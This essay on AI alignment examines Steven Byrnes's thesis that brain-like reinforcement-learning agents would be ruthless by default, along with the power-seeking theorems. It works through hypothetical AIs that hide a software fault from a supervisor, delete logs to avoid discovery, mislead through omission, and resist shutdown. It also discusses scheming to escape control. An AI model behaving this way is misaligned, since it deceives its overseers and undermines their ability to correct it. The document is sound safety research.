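# Would brain-like, model-based AI agents be ruthless consequentialists by default?

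## What is a brain-like agent, and what would make it ruthless?

A brain-like agent is a hypothetical artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that could do the range of things people do, such as inventing technologies and carrying out long projects. It would learn a model of the world, use that model to plan, and keep learning from reward throughout its life, roughly as some researchers think the brain does. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws heavily on neuroscience, has written the most about this idea, which he calls "brain-like AGI".

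Byrnes argues that a brain-like agent would be ruthless unless someone invents a way to prevent it. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he describes an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that is "happy to lie, cheat, and steal, whenever doing so is selfishly beneficial" and indifferent to whether its own programmers live or die. His reason is that planning and reinforcement learning are both ways of finding whatever actions achieve an objective. Byrnes accepts that most people do not behave like this and that today's chatbots mostly do not either, but he thinks the reasons in each case would not apply to a brain-like agent.

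### One decision, step by step

Reinforcement learning is training in which actions and plans that led to reward become more likely. Reward is a signal of how well things are going, which a computer stores as a number. The reward function is the rule for how much reward each event gives. Programmers write this rule for a machine. According to Byrnes, genes supply it in an animal, so that pain counts as bad and eating when hungry counts as good.

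Suppose a woman leaves work with an hour to spare and thinks of going to a café. Her world model, which has learned to predict what happens next and what her own actions would lead to, predicts a short walk, a window seat and good coffee. Her value function, a learned estimate of how good a situation or plan is, scores that prediction at, say, 6. Then she thinks of the gym, which scores 4, and she drops that idea. The café plan stays in mind and leads to further thoughts, such as which street to take, until she is walking there. Model-based planning means predicting the results of several options and choosing the one judged best, as she did here.

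No café reward has arrived yet. The 6 was a forecast, and the reward function reacts only once something happens. When she gets there the coffee is burnt, and the reward is 2. The gap between forecast and reward now corrects the value function:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

Here α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. With α at 0.25, the café's value falls from 6 to 5, which is still higher than the gym's. A second bad visit lowers it to 4.25 and a third to about 3.7, so she goes to the gym on her next free evening.

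Reward often comes long after the choice that earned it, so programmers usually use a version of this rule called temporal-difference learning. It compares the old estimate with the reward just received plus the estimated value of the new situation:

error = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the value of the situation the agent was in, V(s′) is the value of the situation it has reached, r is the reward it received on the way, and γ is a discount factor for future value, usually a little below 1. If the woman sees a long queue through the window, V(s′) is low, so the value of setting out for the café drops before she has tasted anything. Over many repetitions, value spreads backward from rewarding events to the situations that lead to them.

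The world model learns separately, from the difference between what she expected to see and what she saw. This gives a planner an advantage over an agent that only stores values. If a colleague mentions that the café has closed, the predicted result and its score change at once, before she walks there. Someone under habitual (model-free) control would set off anyway, because they act on stored values or learned responses without making a new prediction of the outcome.

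Engineers call the part of such a system that proposes and carries out actions the actor, and the value function the critic. The actor also learns, becoming more likely to propose ideas that turned out better than expected. An agent that combines an actor and a critic with a learned world model is an actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning agent. Byrnes regards a brain-like agent as a variety of this kind of agent that nobody has invented yet.

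His version differs from the textbook one in that the critic scores thoughts of every kind, including memories and half-formed plans. It also has many other learned predictors, which forecast particular bodily events such as tasting something sweet or bursting into tears. Hardwired circuits combine these forecasts with the state of the body and can overrule the critic, which is how an animal short of salt can approach a salty taste it had learned to avoid. Byrnes grants that brain algorithms may be too peculiar to count as "actor-critic" or "model-based" in the narrow textbook sense. He still expects a brain-like agent's safety problems to be less like a language model's than like those of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board games and video games by planning with a learned model.

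### Why Byrnes reads the brain this way

In *Two subsystems*, the third post in his series on brain-like AGI, Byrnes puts more than 90% of the brain, including the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, in a Learning Subsystem. This subsystem "learns from scratch", meaning that it starts without content and acquires it within a lifetime. He calls the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the Steering Subsystem. It holds the innate drives, which serve as a reward function.

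The division explains how genes could shape goals. A genome can build a circuit that reacts to the sight of a large spider, but not one that reacts directly to good reason to believe a spider is nearby, because that belief is a pattern in a world model that did not exist at birth. Byrnes argues that the innate circuits must therefore work from simple signals that the learned predictors supply. Everyday behavior provides evidence for the rest of the account. People foresee that jumping into a lake will make them wet, and a child who touches a hot stove seldom does it twice.

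This reading of the brain is contested, and Byrnes presents it as his own belief, not the consensus of neuroscientists. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a sympathetic account, compares the cortex to an untrained neural network and the Steering Subsystem to a set of rules that evolved early. But it also says that the cortex's inherited architecture contributes to complex thought and that the steering regions can change somewhat. Whole-brain surveys of cell types fit the division fairly well. They find the greatest variety of neurons in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, while the cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons but fewer kinds. One might expect this pattern if the deep regions hold many special-purpose circuits and the cortex and cerebellum repeat a general learning device. The evidence is indirect, since a count of cell types does not show what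 the cells compute.

The thesis about machines could still be true if the claims about the hypothalamus are wrong, because engineers could build an agent of this design whether or not the brain is one. The neuroscience still matters because it is part of why Byrnes expects such a design to succeed, and because it determines how much we can learn about the machine's behaviour from the behaviour of people.

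### Desires about outcomes and desires about acts

An agent of this kind wants something in the sense that it gives high scores to plans that include that thing. Much of the argument about ruthlessness depends on what determines those scores.

A consequentialist desire is about how the future turns out, whatever actions bring it about, while a non-consequentialist desire is about the act itself or the kind of agent one is. Suppose a woman's friend is ill and frightened, and asks her whether the test results look bad. She wants her friend to be well, and a comforting lie might help with that. But she also does not want to be a liar, and this counts against the lie at the moment of telling it, even if nobody would ever find out. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), Byrnes counts a preference between two courses of action as consequentialist if it depends only on the state of the world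 afterwards, especially long afterwards, and as non-consequentialist if what happens along the way can matter for its own sake.

The two kinds of desire can sound alike. Someone who wants as few lies in the world as possible has a desire about an outcome and would tell one lie to prevent five, while someone who does not want to be a liar may refuse.

A consequentialist desire can be generous, such as wanting a friend to be well. A preference that is not about outcomes can be selfish, as in Byrnes's example of a diner who repeatedly pays to exchange his pizza because he enjoys making the waiter run to the kitchen. In moral philosophy, consequentialism is a theory of which acts are right, but the word does not have that meaning here. An agent can have consequentialist desires and no moral views.

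### Ruthless, and by default

An agent is ruthless if it is ready to lie, harm people or break norms whenever that serves its goals, and does not care about those affected for their own sake. Ruthlessness is a disposition, so an agent with a good record can still be ruthless if it keeps its promises only while doing so serves its goals. Ruthlessness does not require malice, and it is harmless in some settings. Byrnes is content for chess programs and chip-design software to be ruthless.

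Much of the worry comes from instrumental convergence, the tendency for the same means to be useful for very different final goals. In *The technical alignment problem*, the tenth post of his series, Byrnes gives the example of an AI that wants to cure cancer. It would do better at this if nobody shut it down or reprogrammed it, if it had more knowledge, money and influence, and if more copies of it were at work. The same things would help an AI that wanted a better solar cell. Similarly, one person may want to stay alive because life is wonderful, while another, old and exhausted, has an instrumental wish to survive in order to finish a novel. Instrumental convergence arises from desires about the future, chiefly the more distant future, because there is then time for money or influence gained now to become useful.

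Imitative learning, a different source of ability, means training a system to predict what a person would do or say and then having it do that. Language models learn this way in their first and largest stage of training, when they predict the next piece of mostly human-written text. Byrnes thinks they got nearly all their abilities from imitation, along with their mostly decent conduct. A brain-like agent would have no such stage. It could watch people and learn a great deal about what they do, but by default it would copy them only when that served something it already wanted.

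"By default" means unless someone invents and deliberately uses a technique to prevent ruthlessness. Byrnes's claim is about one family of algorithms with the kinds of reward function that programmers now know how to write, not about minds in general. He calls ruthlessness "a very specific and strange thing" to expect of something picked at random. He thinks human social instincts are an example of what those reward functions lack, and he is trying to find out how they work. A brain-like agent that turned out kind after training on an ordinary reward function would count against his claim, but one made kind by a specially designed reward function would not.

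### Who makes the claim, and about which systems

The parts of the thesis predate its full form. Byrnes had distinguished the two kinds of desire by the end of 2021. In early 2022 he published *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a fifteen-post series that describes the decision cycle and argues that nobody knows how to use a brain-like AGI safely. *Intro to brain like AGI safety series just finished* (2022), which announced the series' completion, compares the safety-relevant parts of such an AGI to actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning.

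Byrnes made the stronger statement in June 2025 in *Foom & Doom 2*, predicting that, without a conceptual breakthrough, future AI of this type will pursue its goals ruthlessly and will not be even slightly nice. In December 2025, *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* used the phrase "power-seeking ruthless consequentialists" and asked what about human brains keeps most people from fitting that description. The February 2026 post, a dialogue with a fictional optimist, states the thesis most concisely.

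Byrnes names the AI researchers David Silver, Rich Sutton and Yann LeCun among those who also expect general AI to come from reinforcement learning agents or something similar. Expecting this does not commit them to the view that such agents would be ruthless.

All three posts are about future systems. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes finds it implausible that the niceness of present language models is a front for scheming. In the December post, he answers "Beats me" to the question of whether a general AI built from language models would stay nice, because he does not expect that route to reach general AI at all. By February he argued that language models could go far beyond human knowledge only if someone made them search for whatever achieves an outcome, and that they would then be ruthless by default too. The behavior of present chatbots is therefore only indirect evidence about his main claim.

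### Four claims that are often run together

The phrase "power-seeking ruthless consequentialist" combines four claims that are better judged separately: that the agent plans toward outcomes, that it has no competing motives, that it seeks power, and that it gets it.

Planning toward outcomes is common and often harmless. A chess program does it, and so does anyone booking a train. Whether a planner also has motives that conflict with its plans is a separate question, and Byrnes's view on it is less extreme than his titles suggest. He strongly expects a superintelligence to have some consequentialist desires, but he thinks it could have others too. He contrasts this with the view that such a system would by default have only consequentialist desires, which he hesitantly attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. Byrnes's thesis doesn't require that stronger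 view. A default agent might well enjoy solving puzzles for their own sake, but that competing motive wouldn't make anyone safer. His thesis depends on whether the agent lacks the motives that restrain people, such as concern for others or a dislike of lying.

An agent without those restraints may still have no reason to seek power. If it only wants to win the current game, and its world model contains only the board, it cannot form a plan that involves money or computers. Another agent might ruthlessly falsify its test results but want nothing more. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) therefore focuses on power-seeking rather than misalignment in general, the wider problem of AI systems whose aims differ from what their designers intended.

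Seeking power is also different from getting it. A politician who runs for office and loses has still sought power. Similarly, under Byrnes's definition in *Reward Function Design* (2025), an AI that pretends to be cooperative while it looks for a chance to escape control is scheming even if the chance never comes. Success depends on the agent's capabilities and the obstacles it faces. Bounded search means planning that considers only some options and looks only a limited number of steps ahead. It could make an agent fail, or keep it from noticing that power would be useful, but it would not make the agent care about the people in its way.

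## Why would planning and reinforcement learning lead to ruthlessness by default?

Byrnes's main argument starts from what a very capable AI would have to be able to do. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* he has in mind an AI that could found a company and run it for years, or invent a new scientific paradigm, without human help. The argument has roughly these premises:

1. Such feats do not happen by chance. An AI that picked its actions at random would almost certainly never achieve them, so something must select the actions that work.
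2. In practice there are only two ways to select them. The AI can search for actions that lead to an outcome it wants, or it can do what it predicts a skilled person would do.
3. A search for actions that lead to an outcome will settle on any means that works, including lies and harm, unless someone finds a way to prevent this.
4. Imitating people cannot take an AI far beyond what people already know. Only search can.

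It follows that an AI that goes far beyond human knowledge will be ruthless by default.

A brain-like agent plans and learns from reward by definition, so most of this argument is unnecessary for it. The conclusion depends on the claim that search takes any means that works. If that claim is false, the conclusion doesn't follow, even if the other premises are true. Those premises still matter because they support Byrnes's prediction that people will turn from imitation to search, either by building a brain-like agent or by modifying language models.

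In an online comment, Byrnes calls this "the training argument" and ranks it first among three arguments for expecting ruthless AI. The second is that more ruthless systems would win a worldwide race, and the third is about competition inside the agent. He thinks all three have some force but none is "an airtight proof".

### Are search and imitation the only options?

Few people would dispute that something has to select the actions, but there may be more than two ways to do it. A commenter on the post asked for the argument that there are only two. Byrnes replied that conventional programming can also do impressive things, though he doubts that it leads to superintelligence. He added that if another broad approach looked promising, many people would be working on it and he would have heard. This is reasonable evidence about today's methods but weaker evidence about the methods available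 by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, especially since Byrnes himself expects that to take an algorithm nobody has invented.

The same commenter suggested some alternatives. Developers could have a language model reason carefully and at length, then train the next model on the best and most decent of what it wrote. They could then repeat the process. Or engineers could write a scaffold, a conventional program that calls language models at many points. Developers could also combine the two approaches and add a little reinforcement learning.

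Byrnes thinks none of this would get far enough. He argues that some of the careful reasoning will contain mistakes, that the next model will learn those mistakes with more confidence, and that after enough rounds the result would be nonsense. A scaffold would also have to keep new fields of knowledge in the text it passes to its language models, because the models would never have learned those fields in training. He asks readers to imagine a language model from before linear algebra existed, trying to answer hard questions about determinants and eigenvectors from notes alone. The commenter replies that each new model might also be better at noticing its own systematic mistakes, in which case they would not pile up. Neither cites an experiment that settles this. Byrnes concedes that if he is wrong and repeated training on careful reasoning does reach superintelligence, that might be good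 news, though he thinks such a system could also drift away from decent behaviour.

Another commenter pointed out that people learn a great deal from being surprised, which seems to be neither imitation nor the pursuit of a goal. Byrnes agrees, but says that this kind of learning changes beliefs, while his two options are about how an agent chooses what to do. This is a good reply, because a woman who learns that the café has closed can predict her evening better, but the news does not determine whether she would prefer the gym or an early night.

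Victor Levoso asked whether an AI could learn, by imitation, the process people go through when they invent things. Inventors search for what works, but most of them are not ruthless about it, so an AI that copied the whole process might copy their restraint too. Byrnes replied that language models can imitate someone before and after a month of studying a subject, but not how that person learned during the month, at least not well enough to do the same in a field that doesn't exist yet. Levoso thinks developers could probably extend language models until they invented things on their own, but would likely make them ruthless by accident.

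Even so, the objection exposes a gap in the argument, because one system can combine search and imitation, with imitation supplying the aims and search finding the means. Such a system could search and still have decent motives. Byrnes answers that the aims learned from people would fade as the system kept learning from results. This is a claim about how training works, and it doesn't follow from the two options. He argues in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* that this fading has not gone far in present models.

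Reinforcement learning may also need more than the pursuit of reward. The usual theory makes the Markov assumption, that the agent's current state contains everything relevant to predicting what comes next. *Cohering Reinforcement Learning* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup, 2026) notes that this assumption lets researchers treat all intelligent behaviour as a means to reward. In most real situations, though, an agent has to work out for itself what to count as its state, and the paper argues that this requires a second principle, coherence between the agent and its environment. The paper sketches this idea but leaves the full theory for later. An agent could presumably be highly coherent in this sense and still be ruthless.

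### Does going beyond human knowledge require search?

Byrnes cites human history as evidence that planning and reinforcement learning can produce inventions without examples to imitate. People have the same brain design as their ancestors in Pleistocene Africa, who had no science to imitate. Those ancestors and their descendants still invented science, language and industry, which Byrnes attributes to the planning and reinforcement learning in their brains.

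Byrnes also imagines sealing millions of AIs in a box with a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years. They would come up with many ideas and need some way to choose which ones to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, their errors would build up, so he thinks the choice must depend on results. He expects that a box that produced centuries of progress would have to either start with ruthless agents or create them along the way.

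The first part of this is plausible, but keeping ideas that work is very different from being willing to harm people. In one of Byrnes's examples, a mathematician, Bob, tries a proof strategy, fails, and is less likely to try it on a similar problem next time. Byrnes counts this as reinforcement learning and considers it essential to Bob's success, yet it has not made Bob ruthless. On Byrnes's account, that is because Bob also has human social instincts, so the argument again depends on whether an AI would have anything similar.

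*General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) proves that any agent able to generalise to goals that take several steps must have learned a world model. This model can be recovered from the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), and it must become more accurate as the agent performs better or handles more complex goals. So even a system not designed to plan would probably know enough to foresee that a lie would work. The theorem does not establish which goals the agent would use that knowledge to pursue.

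### How search changes an innocent objective

Byrnes calls planning and reinforcement learning "ruthless-ifiers", because they turn harmless-sounding objectives into dangerous ones. Suppose programmers decide that it is good if the person using their AI is happy. They write a reward function that gives 1 if she is happy at the end of the day and 0 if she is not. A planner compares plans by the reward it expects from each, which in this case is the probability that she ends up happy:

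expected reward = 1 × P(happy) + 0 × P(not happy) = P(happy)

"It is good if the person is happy" has become "maximise the chance that the person is happy". A plan to help her with her work might score 0.7, and a plan to drug her by force might score 0.99. The second plan would horrify the programmers, but they did not include her consent in the formula.

In a later piece, *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)* (2026), Byrnes recommends testing any proposed objective by putting the words "ruthlessly maximize" in front of it. For example, an AI that ruthlessly maximised how often its supervisor pressed an "approve" button might kidnap the supervisor's children, even though a reward for each press sounds like a reason to be helpful.

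Real programs do find loopholes of this kind. Byrnes retells the story of a student who used an evolutionary algorithm, which improves programs by repeated variation and selection, to produce a player for five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. The program made moves so far away that its opponent crashed, and it won by default. This is good evidence that search can find methods the programmer never considered, but because the program had no model of people, it is not direct evidence of how an agent that understood people would treat them.

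A reward function can only penalise lies that something detects, which in ordinary training usually means lies that a supervisor notices. The programmers meant "lying is bad", but they built "being caught lying is bad" into the reward. They had therefore replaced the objective before any planning began, whereas in the example of the happy user, the planner found an unwelcome way to achieve the stated objective.

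### The hidden fault

Suppose an AI has written software that contains a fault, and it has to report to its supervisor. It gets a reward of 1 if she is satisfied when she reads the report. An honest report would satisfy her with probability 0.80, and one that hides the fault with probability 0.95. If nothing else affects the reward, the AI hides the fault.

The programmers then add a penalty of 1 for being caught. Let q be the chance that someone later discovers the lie:

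value of an honest report = 0.80

value of hiding the fault = 0.95 − q

Hiding the fault scores higher than reporting it whenever q, the chance of discovery the AI expects, is below 0.15. At 30%, the AI reports the fault because hiding it would score only 0.65. If it expects a 5% chance, hiding scores 0.90 and it lies. A planner can also look for ways to lower q, such as deleting a log or sending the report on a day when the supervisor is busy.

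Raising the penalty to 10 makes the AI lie less often, because it now lies only if the chance of discovery is below 1.5%. But each reduction in that chance is also worth ten times as much to it, which gives it a stronger reason to become good at concealment.

Now suppose the AI gets a fixed penalty of 0.2 for lying itself and none for being caught. Hiding the fault scores 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75, which is less than 0.80, and the score stays the same however well the AI hides it. This penalty works like the dislike of lying in the sick friend example.

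The AI's gain from lying can still outweigh a fixed penalty. If an honest report had only a 0.70 probability of satisfying the supervisor, hiding the fault would again score higher. To prevent this, the penalty would have to be larger than anything the AI could gain by lying, or the AI would have to rule out lies before comparing scores. It is also hard to see how programmers would create the penalty, because they would need a way to identify lies that no person had noticed. Byrnes thinks the obvious reward designs all fail to provide one.

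### Would lying pay?

Some critics think q would stay high. One commenter argued that looking for chances to break the rules could earn less reward than following them if such chances were rare and the punishment severe. He wrote that if he only pretended to care about his friends, he would fail badly in the long run, because people are good at reading each other and it is hard to maintain two stories at once. Pretending would be even harder for an AI, since its overseers could watch everything it did and perhaps inspect its thoughts.

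Byrnes doubts that keeping track of two stories is hard, since people do it whenever they discuss what a character in a television series did and what the actor said about it. He thinks that lying tires most people because of how it makes them feel, and that a ruthless AI would not have those feelings. A superintelligence could also consider what its overseers would be looking for and behave accordingly.

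Even if the critics are right about q, they have only shown that the AI would behave honestly while people watched it closely, which a ruthless agent would do too. Byrnes makes the same point about kindness. When people choose someone to live with, they care whether that person is really kind or only acts kindly out of self-interest, since circumstances may change.

Close supervision can also stop training from favouring an honest AI over a ruthless one. Suppose supervisors check every report so carefully that the chance of discovery is never below 0.3. An AI with a fixed penalty on lying and an AI without one will both report every fault, so they will earn the same reward. Byrnes generalises this point as "strategy-stealing": if honesty is a good way to earn reward, a ruthless agent can notice this and be honest too. He concludes that training is at best neutral between sincerely honest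 agents and ruthless ones, and is more likely to favour the ruthless ones because they can also lie when lying earns more reward.

This argument is less one-sided than he suggests. Where training is neutral, the AI's motive depends on which one it happens to learn first. Training favors ruthlessness only if some of the AI's lies succeed.

### Could the planner care about honesty itself?

Another commenter objected that a planner maximises an internal score from its value function, not anything in the world directly. The agent's behaviour then depends on which of its learned concepts raise or lower that score. These might include obedience, loyalty and keeping promises, in which case an agent could plan very well and still refuse to lie.

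In the hidden-fault example, suppose that early in training the AI often lies and the supervisor catches it 40% of the time. Hiding a fault then earns 0.55 on average, and the value function learns to give such plans a low score. Later the AI becomes much better at concealment, and the chance of discovery falls to 1%. If the low score is attached to the concept of lying, the AI will keep telling the truth. If it is attached to the concept of the supervisor finding out, the planner will predict that she won't, and the AI will lie. The rewards up to that point were the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which agent we have. Byrnes expects the second, based on which concept is easier to learn and which predicts the reward better. He may be right, but this is a prediction about learning, and it does not follow from the fact that the agent plans.

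*An argument that consequentialism is incomplete* also questions whether every goal should be turned into a goal about outcomes. It suggests that goals such as respecting a person's wishes might be better left as they are, but it is undecided on this. A planner could have such goals, because a plan can lose points for what the agent does along the way.

The commenter who described the internal score also warned that a powerful search may find plans that score well on obedience or honesty only because the agent's concept of that trait is slightly wrong. Suppose the AI with the fixed penalty for lying leaves out the one test that would have exposed the fault, then truthfully reports that the software passed every test it ran. This plan has a 0.90 probability of satisfying the supervisor. If the AI's concept of lying covers only false statements, the plan incurs no penalty and scores higher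 than the honest report.

Image classifiers have a similar weakness. Searching for the picture that a classifier rates most highly as an example of some object tends to produce a bizarre image, sometimes one that looks like random static. The FAQ considers penalising plans that differ too much from what the agent has seen before. Byrnes accepts that this would help. But it would also discourage new ideas, which are the main reason for building such an agent, so he expects developers to reduce the penalty until the problem returns.

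The commenter was more hopeful, arguing that an agent that exploited errors in its own world model would also be bad at ordinary work, because it would choose business plans that only looked profitable. Developers would have to solve this problem to make the agent useful, and the solution might also protect its honesty. This argument is only partly convincing, because an agent can learn from the money a company loses on a mistaken business plan, but it gets no such correction when its idea of honesty is too narrow and nobody notices its misleading reports.

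A related objection is that no real agent maximises its reward perfectly. One commenter compared the perfect consequentialist to an infinitely powerful laser, which is easy to describe mathematically but hard to build. Byrnes agrees that perfect maximisation is impossible, but says that his argument does not need it, because an agent that lacks concern for people is ruthless even if it makes mistakes, has inconsistent preferences, or wants something other than the exact reward that the programmers wrote.

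This is a good answer, but the argument then needs another premise. An agent that takes any means that scores well will be ruthless only if harming people doesn't lower the score enough to rule that out. Byrnes therefore has to show that the score would give too little weight, or none, to concern for people unless someone found a way to add it.

### What does "by default" assume?

In Byrnes's dialogue, a fictional optimist objects that Byrnes can't simply declare his view the default and leave everyone else to disprove it. A commenter similarly said that Byrnes seemed to reason from his own definitions of machines that don't exist. These objections would have some force if Byrnes merely assumed that a mind starts out with no concern for others and stays that way until someone corrects it.

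He bases the claim on how these algorithms work and on what people have seen them do. A programmer who goes through a textbook algorithm step by step will find that only the code of the reward function matters, not the programmer's intentions. He adds that people who worked with such algorithms in the 2010s saw them do strange and unwanted things whenever those things scored well.

Byrnes also points out that there is no default reward function. Programmers have to write one, and the result depends on what they write, so "default" is slightly misleading. He expects that every reward function people now know how to write would produce a ruthless agent. Of the many proposals he has looked at, he thinks most would be horrifying if an AI ruthlessly maximised them, are too vague to turn into code, or rely on a trained model that the agent could learn to fool. Each failed proposal makes his claim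 more plausible, but the claim would be false if even one proposal worked.

Byrnes himself accepts that at least one suitable reward function exists, because people have it. Evolution found it by trying variations over a vast number of lives. He cites an estimate by the researcher Ajeya Cotra which implies that evolution used about as much computation as training GPT-5 from scratch a quadrillion times. AI developers cannot run a search that large, so he thinks they will have to work out a good reward function by understanding the problem.

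Developers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper in the philosophy of science, replies to Dan Hendrycks's warning that natural selection would favour selfish AIs. It argues that developers can select AI systems for traits such as docility and obedience, so even a ruthless market need not produce selfish AI. This answers the worry about a race better than it answers the training argument, because developers can only choose among the agents they know how to build. They would also have to judge those agents largely by their behaviour, and a ruthless agent could behave obediently while it was being tested.

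Byrnes says he would definitely feel confused if a company trained a model by reinforcement learning alone, with no imitation of human text, and it turned out not to be ruthless. He would probably feel confused if reinforcement learning changed a language model so much that nobody could recognise its written reasoning as any language, and it still behaved decently. A weaker sign would be evidence that reinforcement learning had given language models abilities almost entirely absent after imitation. He adds that feeling confused is not the same as changing his mind. Of these results, the model trained without human text would come closest to testing his claim about brain-like agents, because imitation could not explain its decency.

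## Do the power-seeking theorems apply to such an agent?

The training argument is about the means an agent would be willing to use. Several researchers have tried to answer mathematically whether an agent would use such means to seek power. They have proved that in certain simplified worlds, keeping options open is the best strategy for most goals. These proofs only partly apply to a brain-like agent, and none shows that it would take control away from people.

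The idea of instrumental convergence goes back to Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gave it its best-known form in 2012. Bostrom listed survival, resources, greater intelligence, better technology and keeping the same goals as useful means, and inferred from their usefulness that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, had imagined a machine that turned the planet and everyone on it into computing equipment to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Critics such as LeCun suspected that such worries came from picturing machines as people.

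Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to clarify this dispute with proofs in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021). Most later work on the question builds on their paper.

### A junction with more exits

The power-seeking theorems use a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between a finite set of states and receives a reward in each one. A policy is optimal if no other policy would earn more reward. The main results are about which moves are optimal for most reward functions.

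Suppose an agent can go left or right. Left leads to outcome A, where it stays for good. Right leads to a junction, from which it can go on to either B or C and stay there. We don't know the rewards, so we draw one for each outcome, independently and from the same continuous distribution. If the agent is patient, meaning that the discount factor γ is very close to 1, whatever it earns while passing through the junction hardly counts. It therefore goes left only if A has the highest of the three rewards, and each outcome has the same chance of that:

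P(right is optimal) = 2/3

With n outcomes behind the junction, the probability is n/(n + 1), which is about 91% for ten outcomes. This depends on the agent being patient, because an agent that cared only about its next reward would compare A with the junction itself and go right half the time.

If A is shutdown and the other outcomes are things a working machine could do, most draws favour staying on. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills them and the game ends, while the other directions lead to thousands of other outcomes. Most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

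The result holds without random draws, for any three different rewards. With rewards of 5, 2 and 1, for example, there are six ways to assign them to A, B and C. A gets the 5 in only two of them, so right is optimal in the other four. Whenever left is better, swapping the rewards of A and B makes right better. In the theorems, "most" means that for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one. The proof requires the larger set to contain a copy of the smaller. It also requires the two branches to be closed off from each other, since an agent that could return from A to the junction would lose little by trying A first.

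Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average value that an agent could achieve from there, taken over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the value of state s if the agent acts optimally for the reward function R, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, and the first factor stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If we draw rewards uniformly between 0 and 1, A has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The junction has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

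This definition doesn't imply that optimal agents seek power. In one environment in the paper, the first of two moves leads to a power of 3/4 and the second to 2/3, yet the first is optimal only a third of the time because it is a detour for most reward functions. Turner had earlier made the more general claim that agents tend to move toward states that give them more control over the future. He softened this in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, where he called one of the links he had proved "a bit tautological".

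### From optimal agents to trained ones

Turner and colleagues state that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. The proofs assume that the agent acts optimally in a finite world and always knows which state it is in, and that reward depends only on the state. They also count every rearrangement of the rewards equally, although designers usually try to write a good reward function. A brain-like agent would see only part of its world, make mistakes, and learn from one particular reward function.

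The assumption of optimality matters least. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the comparison of power to nearly optimal policies. In the junction example, an agent whose average result is less than 1/6 below the best possible still does better from the junction than from A.

Turner and Prasad Tadepalli went further in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They require only that a decision-maker be retargetable, meaning that changing a setting can move its choice from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger. One of their examples is a rule whose setting is a number from 1 to 6. It chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. The rule has no goal, but five of the six values produce B. A rule that always chooses A is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

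A brain-like agent would be retargetable, because programmers could give it a different reward function and it would learn to do something else. This flexibility is much of the reason to build one. But the theorem is about most settings, and programmers do not choose settings at random.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar address this problem in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). Suppose a company trains a warehouse robot and never shuts it down during training. The rewards it receives are consistent with many reward functions, which give the same rewards for moving boxes but different rewards for shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar show that one can swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for some state that the agent can visit repeatedly, without changing any reward it received in training.

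In their model, the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once. If every visit to either state is worth 1 and γ is 0.99, repeated visits to the other state add up to

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100

Shutdown would have to be worth about a hundred times as much per visit to be the better choice. At a γ of 0.5, it would have to be worth only about twice as much, which is why the result requires a high enough discount factor.

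This theorem comes closest to applying to a brain-like agent, because it concerns what an agent does in situations that training did not cover. But it doesn't establish which of the matching reward functions the agent's learned values would resemble. If learning favoured values that make shutdown acceptable, perhaps because training included many other occasions to defer to people, counting the alternatives would be misleading.

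### What a learned world model changes

The theorems compare policies but don't cover how an agent would find a good one. Model-based planning is one way. A planner could predict that a machine can't move boxes once it is switched off, and so avoid an off switch the first time it saw one, even if no past reward had taught it to. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* therefore states its version of the claim for strategic agents that plan, not for optimal policies in general.

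But an agent can plan only with the options its world model contains. Turner and colleagues discuss a model-based agent that starts out knowing nothing about its environment and has an enormous number of possible actions. From one state, half of the actions lead to one outcome and half to another. From a second state, almost every action leads to the same outcome, but one action leads to a second outcome and another leads to a third. An optimal agent has more power in the second state, because it can reach three outcomes instead of two. The learning agent will probably never discover the two rare actions, so in practice the first state gives it more power. They compare this to a lottery, where some policy results in buying the winning ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win.

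The same correction applies to the junction. If n outcomes lie behind it and the agent's model contains only k of them, the agent goes right with probability k/(k + 1). If the agent knows only one of ten outcomes, this probability is 1/2, so the agent no longer tends to go right. A planner that looked only one step ahead would also miss the outcomes behind the junction, unless its learned value function already assigned a high value to such junctions.

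A better world model therefore brings an agent closer to the conditions of the theorems, except for the assumption that its goals are drawn at random. Several philosophers have focused on that assumption.

### Worth having and worth pursuing

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that Bostrom's thesis relies on an inference from the claim that power would be useful to have to the claim that agents are likely to pursue it. Gallow thinks a billion dollars would help him get what he wants, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. He argues that even saying a superintelligence could gain power with few downsides assumes something about its desires, because a downside is something the agent doesn't want.

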